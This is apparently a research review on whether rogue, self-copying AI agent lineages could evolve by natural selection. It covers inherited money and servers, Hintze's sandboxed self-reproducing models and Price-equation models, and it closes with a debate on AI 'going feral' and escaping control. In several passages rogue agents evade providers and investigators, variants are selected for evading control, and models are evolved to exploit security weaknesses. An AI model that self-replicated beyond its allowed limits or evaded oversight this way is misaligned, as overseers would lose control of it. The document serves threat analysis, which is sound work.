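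Sharing an account also exposes all the copies that use it to the same risk. Suppose a lineage has 100 copies and a provider closes each account with a probability of 10 percent a month. If every copy has its own account and the closures are independent, about ten copies lose access each month. If they all share one account, there is a 10 percent chance each month that all 100 lose access, and otherwise none do. The average loss is the same, but closing a shared account affects every copy regardless of its traits, so selection cannot favor some copies over others.

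Accounts can also be hard to replace. AISI found that leading models of early 2025 struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require. Where that is still true, a copy that inherits an account would gain access it might struggle to get on its own, as well as any money in the account.

### Two agents with identical files

Suppose agents F and G have identical files, but by luck F has 20 servers and G has 5. Each makes four copies of itself and divides its servers equally among itself and the copies, so F's copies get four servers each and G's get one.

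Before the copies can reproduce, each server has a 50 percent chance of failing. A copy survives if at least one of its servers does. One of F's copies loses all four with a probability of (1/2)^4, or 1/16, so on average 3.75 of F's four copies survive, compared with 2 of G's. Each remaining server then earns enough to rent four more, and the surviving copies reproduce by the same rule. The table gives averages and leaves out the parents once they have reproduced:

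| Parents | Surviving copies per parent, F's line | Surviving copies per parent, G's line | Size of new generation, F's line | Size of new generation, G's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 3.75 | 2 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Their copies | 2.92 | 2 | 10.9 | 4 |
| Third generation | 2.42 | 2 | 26.5 | 8 |
| Fourth generation | 2.20 | 2 | 58.2 | 16 |

F and its copies leave more surviving copies than G and its copies, even though their behavioral traits are the same. On average, F leaves 1.75 more than G, and each of F's copies leaves 0.92 more than each of G's. The slope between these averages is 0.92/1.75, or 0.52, which an observer could easily mistake for a heritability of about one half.

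The resemblance fades because random failures use up the extra servers in F's line, but the line keeps its lead in numbers. It is 3.6 times as large as G's by the end of the table, and over further generations the ratio approaches 4, the ratio of F's servers to G's at the start.

### How an observer could be misled

Suppose F's prompt also contains a harmless quirk, such as ending every message with "Best wishes", and G's does not. After four rounds of copying, the quirk has spread from half of the agents to 78 percent. In every generation, agents with the quirk have left more copies on average than agents without it. An observer who did not know about the servers might conclude that polite messages help agents reproduce.

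Unequal resources can also hide a useful trait. Suppose instead that G's files contain a better maintenance routine, so each of its servers has a 60 percent chance of surviving instead of 50. G's line then leaves 2.4 surviving copies per parent in every generation. F's line still leaves more per parent for the first three generations, and G's line does not become the larger of the two until the eighth. An observer who stopped after three generations would conclude that G's routine was worse.

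The correlation can even be negative. If F gave each copy only one server, it could make 19 copies, of which 9.5 would survive on average. Each survivor would leave only 2 surviving copies, fewer than the 2.92 that F's better-supplied copies leave. The agent with more offspring would have less successful offspring. *Niche Construction* notes that maternal inheritance can similarly make an animal population change at first in the opposite direction from the one selection favors.

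Biologists separate the effects of inherited traits from those of parental care by moving young animals to other parents' nests. Researchers could do something similar with agents by giving copies from different lineages the same money and servers. The difference between F's and G's copies would then disappear in the first example, but G's copies would do better in the example with the maintenance routine.

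Correcting statistically for wealth would be riskier than such an experiment. If C is rich because of its 30 percent rule, comparing it only with equally rich agents would remove the rule's advantage from the comparison.

### An experiment with real money

The best-documented case of agents with separate funds comes from Spore.fun, an experiment that a team at Phala Network launched in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing from its own treasury. When the total market value of an agent's token reached $500,000, a program created offspring with their own wallets. People designed these rules and could shut the agents down, so they were not rogue.

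Two of the offspring, Adam and Eve, had identical code. Speculators put large sums into both agents' tokens almost immediately, and Hu and Rong concluded that public attention could matter more than anything in an agent's code. Even so, the founder had 13 descendants over four generations, and none of them was still running when Hu and Rong wrote their paper. The founder was still running, and its wallet held about $114,000 on May 18, 2025.

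Passing on money also exposed the agents to a danger that copying files would not. Traders watched the public wallets that paid for new launches and bought up the offspring's tokens as soon as they appeared, which wiped out one generation. The developers wrote defenses for later generations. The agents also depended on a social media company that could suspend their accounts. Hu and Rong do not compare the wealth of parents and offspring across generations, so their study can't show how strongly wealth was inherited.

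### When resources change the files

Inherited resources have a more lasting effect if they lead to changes in the files. If F can afford to fine-tune its model and G cannot, F can pass the new weights to its copies, which will still have them after the money is gone.

A lack of money can also cause lasting changes. If G can afford only a small machine, it may have to round its weights to 4 bits, and its descendants may still have the rounded weights even if they become rich. F and G would then differ in their files, and perhaps in their behavior, because of a difference in wealth that began as luck.

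Resources can also affect how traits are expressed. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* mathematically models how one trait can create a resource that changes the expression of a second trait. Similarly, an agent that habitually saves money could afford enough computing to run an inherited skill library that it otherwise couldn't. Several earlier generations might have been too poor to run the library and passed it on without it affecting their behavior.

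Third, inherited resources could change which traits selection favors. *Niche Construction* uses the example of earthworms, which gradually alter the soil over many generations. Selection on another trait, such as how much mucus a worm produces, responds only after a delay and can continue for some time after the worms stop altering the soil. In a lineage of agents, savings could grow until they covered the rent on enough servers to run a large model, and selection could then favor traits that work well only with such a model. If the agents stopped saving, this selection would continue only as long as they could pay to rent the servers.

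## Experiments with language models that reproduce themselves

A few experiments combine self-copying with inherited change. In these, a neural network produces the hereditary material for its own offspring, and its copying errors act as mutations. Most of the networks are thousands of times smaller than the models that run agents. The replication tests did not track inherited differences, and in the experiments on merging, adapters and scaffolds, outside programs handled reproduction.

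### Networks that copy a genotype with errors

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights. When the network also had to classify images, there was a trade-off between the two tasks, and training favored classification over copying. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, trained a network to reproduce the code that trains it.

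Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved a population of such networks, which they call SeRANNs. Each SeRANN has a genotype of 100 bits. A separate decoder translates the bits into Python code that specifies the network's layers and training settings. Offspring do not inherit weights. Each network starts with random ones and trains on two tasks, recognizing handwritten digits and copying strings of 100 bits. The training loss is

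loss = α × (loss on digits) + (1 − α) × (loss on copying)

The genotype sets α, so offspring can inherit a different balance between the tasks. After training, the network receives its own genotype as input and outputs its offspring's genotypes, in which any wrong bits are mutations. Networks that recognize more digits get more offspring, and a program removes any offspring whose code does not run. Most random changes to Python code would break it, so Shvartzman and Ram trained the decoder to tolerate small errors in the genotype. Many mutations therefore have little or no effect on the code.

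The experiment ran 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations, which took about ten weeks at 17.5 minutes per generation on eight data-center processors. Twenty-four mutations spread through the whole population, and 16 changed the code. The average number of errors per copied genotype fell from as many as 7 to 0.04, partly because mutations lowered α, which shifted training toward copying. Some later mutations reduced errors by 2 to 13 percent while lowering digit accuracy by less than 0.1 percent.

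A mutation in generation 805 had the opposite effect. It moved one layer from copying to digit recognition, which raised accuracy from 93 to 96 percent. But errors rose from less than 0.02 to 5.5 per genotype, and only 6 percent of the offspring had working code. One surviving offspring happened to carry further mutations that reversed the change.

### A program that trains its successor

Hintze tested several ways in which a language model could reproduce. In the simplest, the genome is a text, a Python program that a model has memorized. Each generation has four steps:

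1. A sandbox runs the genome, which writes a training program.
2. The training program trains a new model to output the genome, byte by byte, after the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The sandbox gives the new model this prompt and samples its reply at a temperature of 1.
4. The reply becomes the offspring's genome, including any sampling errors.

The sandbox supplied the processors, the Python software, the prompt and the sampling. It blocked network access and kept each model from reading its parent's folder, so no model could copy its parent's weight file. Hintze compares the sandbox to a host cell, which provides the machinery a virus needs to reproduce. A rogue agent would have to find and pay for the equivalent itself.

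The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The three samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, which implies an average error rate of about one byte in 5,400. None of the other 17 offspring could reproduce. Nearly the whole genome was code, and a Python program usually fails if even one character is wrong. In one case, the filename in the command to save the model changed from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", so the sandbox could not find the file.

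To test whether offspring inherit harmless errors, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these genomes. When Hintze asked other models to write one, five of nine leading models and two of seven open-weight models succeeded. None of the 18 models run locally in 4-bit form did. The smallest successful model had 27 billion weights, so the models in these experiments were far too small to have designed their own genomes.

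### Selection for accurate copying

Selection can improve a genome gradually only if some mutations change it slightly without breaking it. Hintze therefore added 48 comment lines, called genes, each containing a small calculation such as "a=a+2". The training program combines their results to set the new model's size, the learning rate and the length of training. A damaged gene shifts one of these settings a little but can't crash the program, because Python skips comments.

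The starting genome had a deliberately low learning rate. Its models memorized it poorly, and only 5.5 percent of their offspring were exact copies. Hintze started a population of 100 and gave each member the same computing budget. The number of offspring was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

- B is the budget, 40 trillion arithmetic operations.
- C is the cost of training the model.
- R is the cost of each offspring, 1 trillion operations.

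Training the starting model took 15.6 trillion operations, which left enough of the budget for 24 offspring, of which one or two were exact copies. The sandbox drew the next 100 members at random from all the offspring, including broken ones. A genome could therefore spread by using fewer operations for training, which allowed more offspring, or by copying itself accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

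After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted the line break between two genes, which made both unreadable:

| Genome | Effect of the mutation | Training cost (trillion operations) | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting genome | – | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| With the mutation from generation 2 | Slightly larger model, longer training allowed | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
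| With the mutation from generation 3 as well | Learning rate 2.5 times as high | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

All 88 working members of the last generation had both mutations. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 working members in each of generations 1 to 3. The result comes from one population that began with an obvious fault, so it shows that selection can correct poor copying but not how often this would happen.

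In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used in training, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population went extinct in generation 18. Similarly, counting the copies a rogue agent starts without checking whether they run could overestimate how well a variant reproduces.

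### Variation in only one part of the genome

Hintze also tested whether a lineage could learn a task while it reproduced. The task was a simple game in which small and large blocks fall toward a paddle that has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The paddle's sensors have a gap between them, so a single reading isn't enough to tell the sizes apart, and the paddle's controller needs a memory of earlier readings. The controller was a comment line of 64 letters in the genome. Each letter gave the response to one combination of sensor readings and memory.

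If a model memorizes its whole genome well, the controller hardly ever changes. Hintze's training program therefore showed the model eight versions of the genome, in which each controller letter had a 1 in 16 chance of being random. The model learned to reproduce the code reliably but the controller slightly less so, and its offspring differed from it in about four of the 64 controller letters. If the whole 3,495-byte genome had changed at that rate, about 214 other bytes would have changed too, almost certainly breaking the program. Some disease-causing bacteria similarly have a few stretches of DNA that mutate much faster than the rest.

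At each step, the sandbox scored the controllers of 20 offspring and continued with the best one that could reproduce. The starting controller handled 47.5 percent of the blocks correctly, and the best possible controller without memory handles 77.5 percent. The lineage passed that level within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one processor. When an ordinary program mutated the 64 letters instead, controllers improved about as fast. The language model therefore did not speed up the search, but the experiment showed that a self-reproducing model can adapt to an outside task.

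Only the controller's score counted, and other parts of the genome deteriorated. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for each copy, and one at step 97 prevented the training program from trying three of the twelve possible letters.

Two other lineages, which Hintze selected for cheap and accurate copying, carried text that did not affect their success:

- One carried a short story. After 300 steps, the story had shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and lost its title and part of its meaning. The shrinkage was not entirely neutral, since a shorter genome costs less to copy. The lineage also cut its copying cost more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing the layer that lets a model combine information from different parts of a text.
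- The other carried 100 questions with answers, and its first model could answer all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines contained errors and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

A memory file that agents copied in the ordinary way would not deteriorate like this, though one that each generation rewrote might.

Hintze considers tiny models like these the more immediate danger because evolving them takes so little computing power. Someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness rather than catching blocks.

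### Random changes to the weights

In another experiment, the weights were the genome. Each model had 10,761 weights and output a 2,030-byte program. The program loaded the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring, so no training was needed. The program also contained a controller for the block game, and models with better controllers had more offspring. An error in the program's text could spoil one offspring, but later generations inherited only the weights.

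Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. All started with a controller that handled 50 percent of the blocks correctly:

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average number of weights changed per copy | Average score at the end (%) | Highest score of any population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57 | 65 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 59 | 73 |
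| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 77 |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57 | 68 |

No population came close to a perfect score. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. At the lower rates, the share of models that could still reproduce fell from about 90 percent to between 26 and 75 percent. About 70 percent of each model's output was code for reproduction, so most mutations that changed the output damaged this code. In the lineage that mastered the game, only the controller had been allowed to vary.

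Twelve populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, nearly every working model wrote the same two characters, "#0", in the middle of the line that changes the weights. The "#" turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program saved an exact copy. Hintze then prevented models identical to their parents from having offspring. All 80 populations under this rule died out.

These results may exaggerate how much damage random changes would do to a large model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often a random change improved its score on a given task. The improved versions tended to do worse on other tasks, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The experiment tested only one round of changes, though, while a lineage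 would accumulate them over many generations.

A typical agent also keeps its copying code in an ordinary file, whereas Hintze's models had to write it out correctly in every generation. A mutation in the agent's weights could still make it worse at using the code, but would not corrupt the code itself.

An agent might also choose its changes instead of making them at random. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights and blocked all ordinary training. The version with 27 billion weights examined its mistakes on mathematics problems, wrote new values for some weights and tested the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. In five of eight such sessions, it withdrew its edits because they had not helped enough. The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights made edits that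 left them unable to solve any problems, and the smallest version made no edits. Fan and colleagues did not study reproduction, but copies of an edited weight file would inherit the edit.

### Why selection lowers the mutation rate

Copying became more accurate in the SeRANN experiment, in Hintze's population of text genomes and in the 12 populations that stopped mutating. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a parent that makes fewer errors has more working offspring. Suppose one in ten offspring is broken in an ordinary line and none is broken in a line that has stopped mutating. The ratio of exact copiers to the others then grows by about 11 percent per generation. If the exact copiers started as 1 percent of the population, they would make up half of it after about 44 generations, unless chance eliminated them early.

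Mutation can also help a lineage by occasionally producing an improvement, but that benefit may come too late. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, using digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. An intermediate mutation rate is best for adaptation, because a population needs some mutations but most are harmful. On rugged landscapes, where a lineage may have to get worse before it can get better, selection did not settle on the best rate.

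Selection does not always favor accurate copying. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which larger mutations became dominant when the environment changed faster or more drastically. A rogue lineage might face similar conditions if providers kept changing their security checks.

In living things, the mutation rate never reaches zero, because perfect copying would take too many resources and selection is too weak to remove the last few errors. A computer can copy a file exactly with very little computation. Hintze therefore argues that evolution in self-copying models may be self-limiting, because a lineage that starts to copy perfectly can no longer adapt. This argument applies to changes that arise from copying errors, but an agent that copied its files perfectly could still change them on purpose between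 copies.

### Teaching a new model from the beginning

A genome of a few thousand bytes can't contain what a real language model has learned. Hintze therefore tested whether a model could train its offspring, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and is one of the smallest pretrained models. It was too small to write a genome, so Hintze fine-tuned it to output one that was 14,258 bytes long. When the sandbox ran this genome, one program sampled text from the parent, and another distilled the parent into a new model that started with random weights. The new model also trained on the genome at intervals.

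The child learned the genome well. After 2 billion tokens of text, 13 of 16 offspring genomes worked and 11 were exact copies. It learned much less of what its parent knew:

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 100 factual questions, correct answers | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming tasks, attempts passed (%) | 81 | 39 |
| Medium programming tasks, attempts passed (%) | 64 | 14 |
| Hard programming tasks, attempts passed (%) | 34 | 0 |

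On seven standard benchmarks, Hintze measured recovery, the share of the parent's advantage over guessing that the child retained:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

Recovery is the share of the parent's lead over guessing that the child keeps. If guessing gives 25 percent and the parent scores 65, a child that scores 45 has a recovery of 0.5. The child's average recovery was 0.36. It did best on science questions that came with a helpful paragraph (0.78) and recovered nothing on a set of harder science questions. It also kept more of the facts its parent was surest of than of other facts. Still, the child had trained on less than a ten-thousandth as much text as Qwen's developers used for the original model.

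More text would help, but it is unclear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line, which would keep rising, fits the data equally well.

Sampling the text and training the child took about two days on an H200, at a rental cost of $100 to $200, or three days on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days to produce and retain about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge. Producing 100 such children on one RTX 5090 would take about four and a half years, which Hintze considers infeasible. But separate machines could produce the children in parallel. At the H200 rental price, a generation of 100 would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a well-funded lineage.

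The bigger problem may be the loss of knowledge in each generation. If every child recovered 0.36 of its parent's advantage, a grandchild would have 0.13 of the original's. Hintze did not measure this loss over two generations. One child's genome did train a grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and none of the grandchild's offspring worked. Gilestro found that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output loses variants exactly as a small population loses genes by chance. How far real data counteracts this loss depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the total.

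The smallest model that could write a working genome is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, so training it would take about 45 times as much computing per token. No model in these experiments could both design its own genome and teach a child using little computing.

### Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy

A rogue agent would have little reason to rebuild its model in every generation, since copying the weights takes little compute and preserves everything the model has learned. Hintze proposed, but did not test, a form of reproduction in which each copy fine-tunes its weights on inherited and partly changed examples. This would combine the efficiency of copying with continued variation.

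In the invented lineage, C would pass on its weights and the few hundred examples that trained it to spend 30 percent of its income on servers. A copy might change some of the examples to 35 percent, retrain, and pass on the new weights and examples. A damaged example would rarely be fatal, unlike a damaged line of Python, because one bad example among hundreds has little effect on training. Random changes to the examples would therefore probably kill far fewer offspring than random changes to Hintze's text genomes did.

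To test this, researchers would need to let a population of models inherit and alter their training examples for many generations, with each set of examples spreading according to how many working offspring its models produce. They would also need to check whether the models kept altering the examples, since a lineage could stop doing so, just as 12 of Hintze's populations stopped changing their weights. Hintze would call such a process "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, but Lewontin's principles would apply to it either way.

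## Which channels natural selection could act on

Selection can spread a change only if the change makes an agent leave more copies and enough of those copies keep it. The table compares the channels on the figures given so far. M marks a value measured in a laboratory system, and I marks an inference from how the channel works. Exact file copying counts as measured because a checksum can confirm it. The costs and times are for making one change, not for copying the agent.

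| Channel | Copy fidelity | Effect on behavior | Cost | Time | Shared base model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file, rounded to 4 bits | Exact (M) | Compliance with harmful requests shifted by up to 10 points in one study (M) | Almost nothing (I) | Minutes (I) | No (I) |
| Fine-tuned weights | Exact if only copied (M); 7–20% of a planted behavior left after retraining (M) | Coding score raised from 0 to 37% (M) | Under $35 for a small model (M) | About 9 hours (M) | No (I) |
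| Adapter | Exact (M) | Broad misconduct, even at rank 1 (M) | $1–$4 (I) | 20–75 minutes (M) | Yes (M) |
| Merging | 1–96% of a trait kept, depending on the partner (M) | Mathematics score raised from 30 to 52% after 1,000 trials (M) | Almost nothing for one merge (I) | Minutes for one merge (I) | Yes (M) |
| Distillation | 87% of correct film tags kept (M); often much less for hidden traits (M) | Hidden preference raised from 8 to 42% (M) | A few dollars (I) | 38 minutes on a phone (M) | Not for visible behavior (M); usually for hidden traits (M) |
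| Prompts and code | Exact if copied (M) | Software score raised from 20 to 50% over 80 rounds (M) | About $275 per round, with testing (M) | About 4 hours per round, with testing (M) | No (M) |
| Memory files and skills | Exact if copied (M); one rewrite can erase nearly everything (M) | Success changed by up to 17 points either way (M) | Cents (I) | Minutes (I) | No (I) |
| Money and servers | Divided among the copies (I) | More or fewer copies, same conduct (I) | The resource itself (I) | Immediate (I) | No (I) |

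Adapters and copied text seem best suited to natural selection, because they can be copied exactly and can take a practically unlimited number of forms. Text is also easy to change and works with many models. A fine-tuned weight file is copied as exactly as an adapter until a descendant retrains it. Rounding produces only a handful of variants, and merging and distillation often weaken a trait as they pass it on.

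However, apart from the work on tiny self-reproducing networks, these experiments measured how changes affect test scores and conduct, not how many copies an agent leaves. A note that raises an agent's success at its jobs by 17 points might double its lineage's growth or make no difference.

### The Price equation

The short form of the Price equation given earlier covers only selection. The full equation also includes differences between parents and their copies:

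Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is an agent's value for some trait, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is the number of copies an agent leaves, divided by the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the selection term. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz is the difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. E(w Δz), the transmission term, averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to those with more copies.

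For a single variant, z is 1 for agents that carry it and 0 for the rest, so z̄ is the variant's share of the population. If all copies are exact, Δz is zero and selection accounts for the whole change in z̄, as *The Price Equation Program* points out.

Suppose ordinary agents leave 2 copies each and then shut down. One percent of agents have a note in their memory files that lets them leave 3 copies, and 95 percent of those copies keep the note. The average agent leaves 2.01 copies, so w is 3/2.01, or 1.493, for an agent with the note. The two terms for the first generation are:

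- selection: 0.01 × 1.493 − 0.01 = 0.0049
- transmission: 0.01 × 1.493 × (−0.05) = −0.0007

The note's share therefore rises by 0.42 percentage points, to 1.42 percent. Repeating the calculation gives the first row of this table. The other rows show a note that only 60 percent of copies keep, and an adapter that gives a smaller advantage but always copies exactly:

| Variant | Copies left | Copies that keep the change | Share after 10 generations (%) | Share in the long run (%) |
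|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note, 95% retention | 3 | 2.85 | 25 | 85 |
| Note, 60% retention | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Adapter, exact copies | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6 | nearly 100 |

Each carrier of the note with 60 percent retention leaves 3 copies, but on average only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of those copies keep the note. An ordinary agent leaves 2 copies, so the note disappears. The break-even retention is two-thirds. The better-kept note levels off at 85 percent of the population, where losses in copying cancel its advantage. The adapter would pass that level in generation 35. If a generation took six months, that would take more than 17 years, and the lineage would probably have moved to a new base model long before then, losing some or all of the adapter's benefit. In practice, a large advantage with slightly unreliable copying could matter more than a small advantage with perfect copying.

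Selection does not always make a population better at reproducing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low. In the example, if every agent started with the better-kept note, the average number of copies would fall from 3 toward 2.85 as some copies lost the note.

### What the example leaves out

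The example ignores luck, which could easily eliminate a variant that only a few agents carry. It also assumes that the note causes its carriers' success. *Price's equation made clear* explains that not every covariance represents selection. For instance, if some agents inherit both money and a harmless quirk, the money could help them reproduce, and the quirk would then covary with reproduction without contributing to it.

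An agent's parts may also have different ancestors. C's copy might download its weights from a public site, get its adapter from C and take half its notes from an unrelated agent. An observer would then need a separate Price equation for each part. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) counts those who imitate an ancestor, as well as its offspring, as descendants in the equation. Likewise, every memory file that receives a note could count as a descendant of that note.

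For the agents themselves, such borrowing usually weakens selection. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* models a population in which each offspring takes its behavior from its parent with probability v, and otherwise from a random member of the parents' generation. If v were one half in the adapter example, selection would change the adapter's share half as much per generation, because half the copies would take their adapter, or lack of one, from an agent chosen regardless of how well it had reproduced.

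A whole population can also change at once. Suppose a company replaces the model behind an API that all the agents use, and each agent starts to spend 5 percentage points more on servers. The average rises by 5 points, all of it through the transmission term. If the new model instead made all the agents spend exactly 20 percent, the variation would disappear, and selection on spending would stop until new differences arose. Something similar may happen in human culture. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that traditions may appear well designed more because of biases in how people pass them on than because of selection.

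In the example, copying errors only remove the note, but an agent could also write it on purpose after working out that it would help. If 2 percent of ordinary agents' copies start with the note for this reason, its share reaches 63 percent after ten generations instead of 25 percent. In the first generation, the transmission term adds 1.9 percentage points and selection adds only 0.5. Unlike the populations that stopped mutating, a lineage that copied its files perfectly could still gain new variants, because its agents could change the files deliberately.

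Learning can affect selection even if an agent doesn't save what it learns. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls this nonheritable learning and credits the psychologist James Mark Baldwin with recognizing that it can speed up evolution. An agent that quickly learned each new client's habits might leave more copies even if it deleted its notes after every job. Selection would then favor the prompt or weights that made it a fast learner.

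### A model of chosen and inherited improvements

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) compares how fast a population adapts with and without such improvements. An invented case makes its abstract model easier to follow. Suppose a lineage can place agents in two regions, East and West. In each generation, investigators clear one region completely, and each agent in the other region leaves the same number of copies. East is the safe region with probability p, and a fraction f of the lineage's agents are there.

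If all the agents were in East, the lineage would die out the first time investigators cleared it. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest when f equals p. For any other f, the growth it loses per generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

This is the same divergence used to measure the gap between a teacher's and a student's probabilities in distillation. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8 percent less per generation than it could.

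In their main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new best behavior, and the rest have the old one. The population can adapt in three ways:

- Darwinian: inherited behavior never changes, so the population improves only as the better lineage outgrows the other.
- Lamarckian: the other lineage also learns, and its f moves 10 percent of the remaining distance toward 0.6 in each generation (0.4, 0.42, 0.438 and so on).
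- Agent-directed: before learning, the other lineage tries one or more variants, each of which closes a random share of the distance, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best.

The table shows the average number of generations until the population's growth regret falls to a given share of its starting value, over 200,000 simulations:

| Regret remaining (%) | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
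|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations by Lo and Zhao's formula. A lineage that learns can adapt without being replaced by another. Trying more variants always helps, but each one helps less than the one before. If variants cost money, the cheapest strategy is to try only a few, or none if the problem is hard enough.

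Inherited learning can be slower than selection. The 10 percent learning rate combines how much an agent learns with how much of that its copies inherit. At a rate of 1 percent, reducing regret to 1 percent takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone takes. A lineage could have such a low rate if it learned a lot but lost most of its notes in rewriting.

The model also suggests that effective learning weakens natural selection. As the lineages become more alike, their growth rates converge, and in the long run the speed of adaptation depends only on learning and search. A rogue lineage could therefore adapt quickly even if natural selection contributed very little.

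This holds only if the lineage is learning the right thing. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents approach the wrong target just as fast, and trying more variants only gets them to it sooner. Selection can correct the population because it depends on real reproduction instead of the evaluator's score, but the correction is slow if the error is small. With a target of 0.65 instead of 0.6, the correct lineage's advantage per generation would be 0.005, about a fifteenth of the 0.081 in the main example. If no lineage had the correct behavior, selection could not correct the error, since the model has no mutation.

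These results rely on assumptions that favor agents, at least when the evaluator has the right target, because every variant is then assumed to be an improvement and the evaluator to reliably pick the best one. But in the experiments on fine-tuning and self-modifying code, many changes made agents worse. A rogue agent would also have to find its own evaluator.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether AI is close to evolving in this way. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies already subjects AI to natural selection, which tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to predict selfishness. They used the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places populations along several dimensions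 according to how closely they resemble typical evolution by natural selection. Here are some of those dimensions, applied to a rogue lineage:

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | A rogue lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact, unless agents change the files |
| Variation | Plentiful and mostly small | Large or small, and often deliberate |
| Source of traits | One or two parents | Parents, other lineages and public downloads |
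| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Traits, but also inherited money and luck |
| Choice of who reproduces | Blind | Partly the agents, partly markets and investigators |

Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important difference, especially when it determines which ones reproduce. People have bred many dogs to be gentle, and AI companies similarly choose which models to develop and release. On this view, AI is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for killing. They agree that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without supervision, but they think even those systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

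In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took a more worried view in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios even very simple self-copying systems develop cheating and parasitism. Their proposals include restricting replication and treating model variants as genetic material. According to Rana and Singh, these variants include adapters, fine-tuned models and merges. Prompts and memory files deserve the same treatment because, by the figures in the first table, they copy at least as faithfully and are easier to change.

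Breeding AI could also go wrong, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Breeders made farm animals easier to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. Any imperfect attempt to control its reproduction would favor the variants best at evading that control, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

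Boudry answered Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's points in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and published a shorter version as a letter in *PNAS*, the journal that had published their paper. They had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that people chose its tests and none of its agents reproduced in the wild. They had also argued that open models have too many users, with too many aims, for anyone to control how the models evolve. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for different purposes without a central plan. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control.

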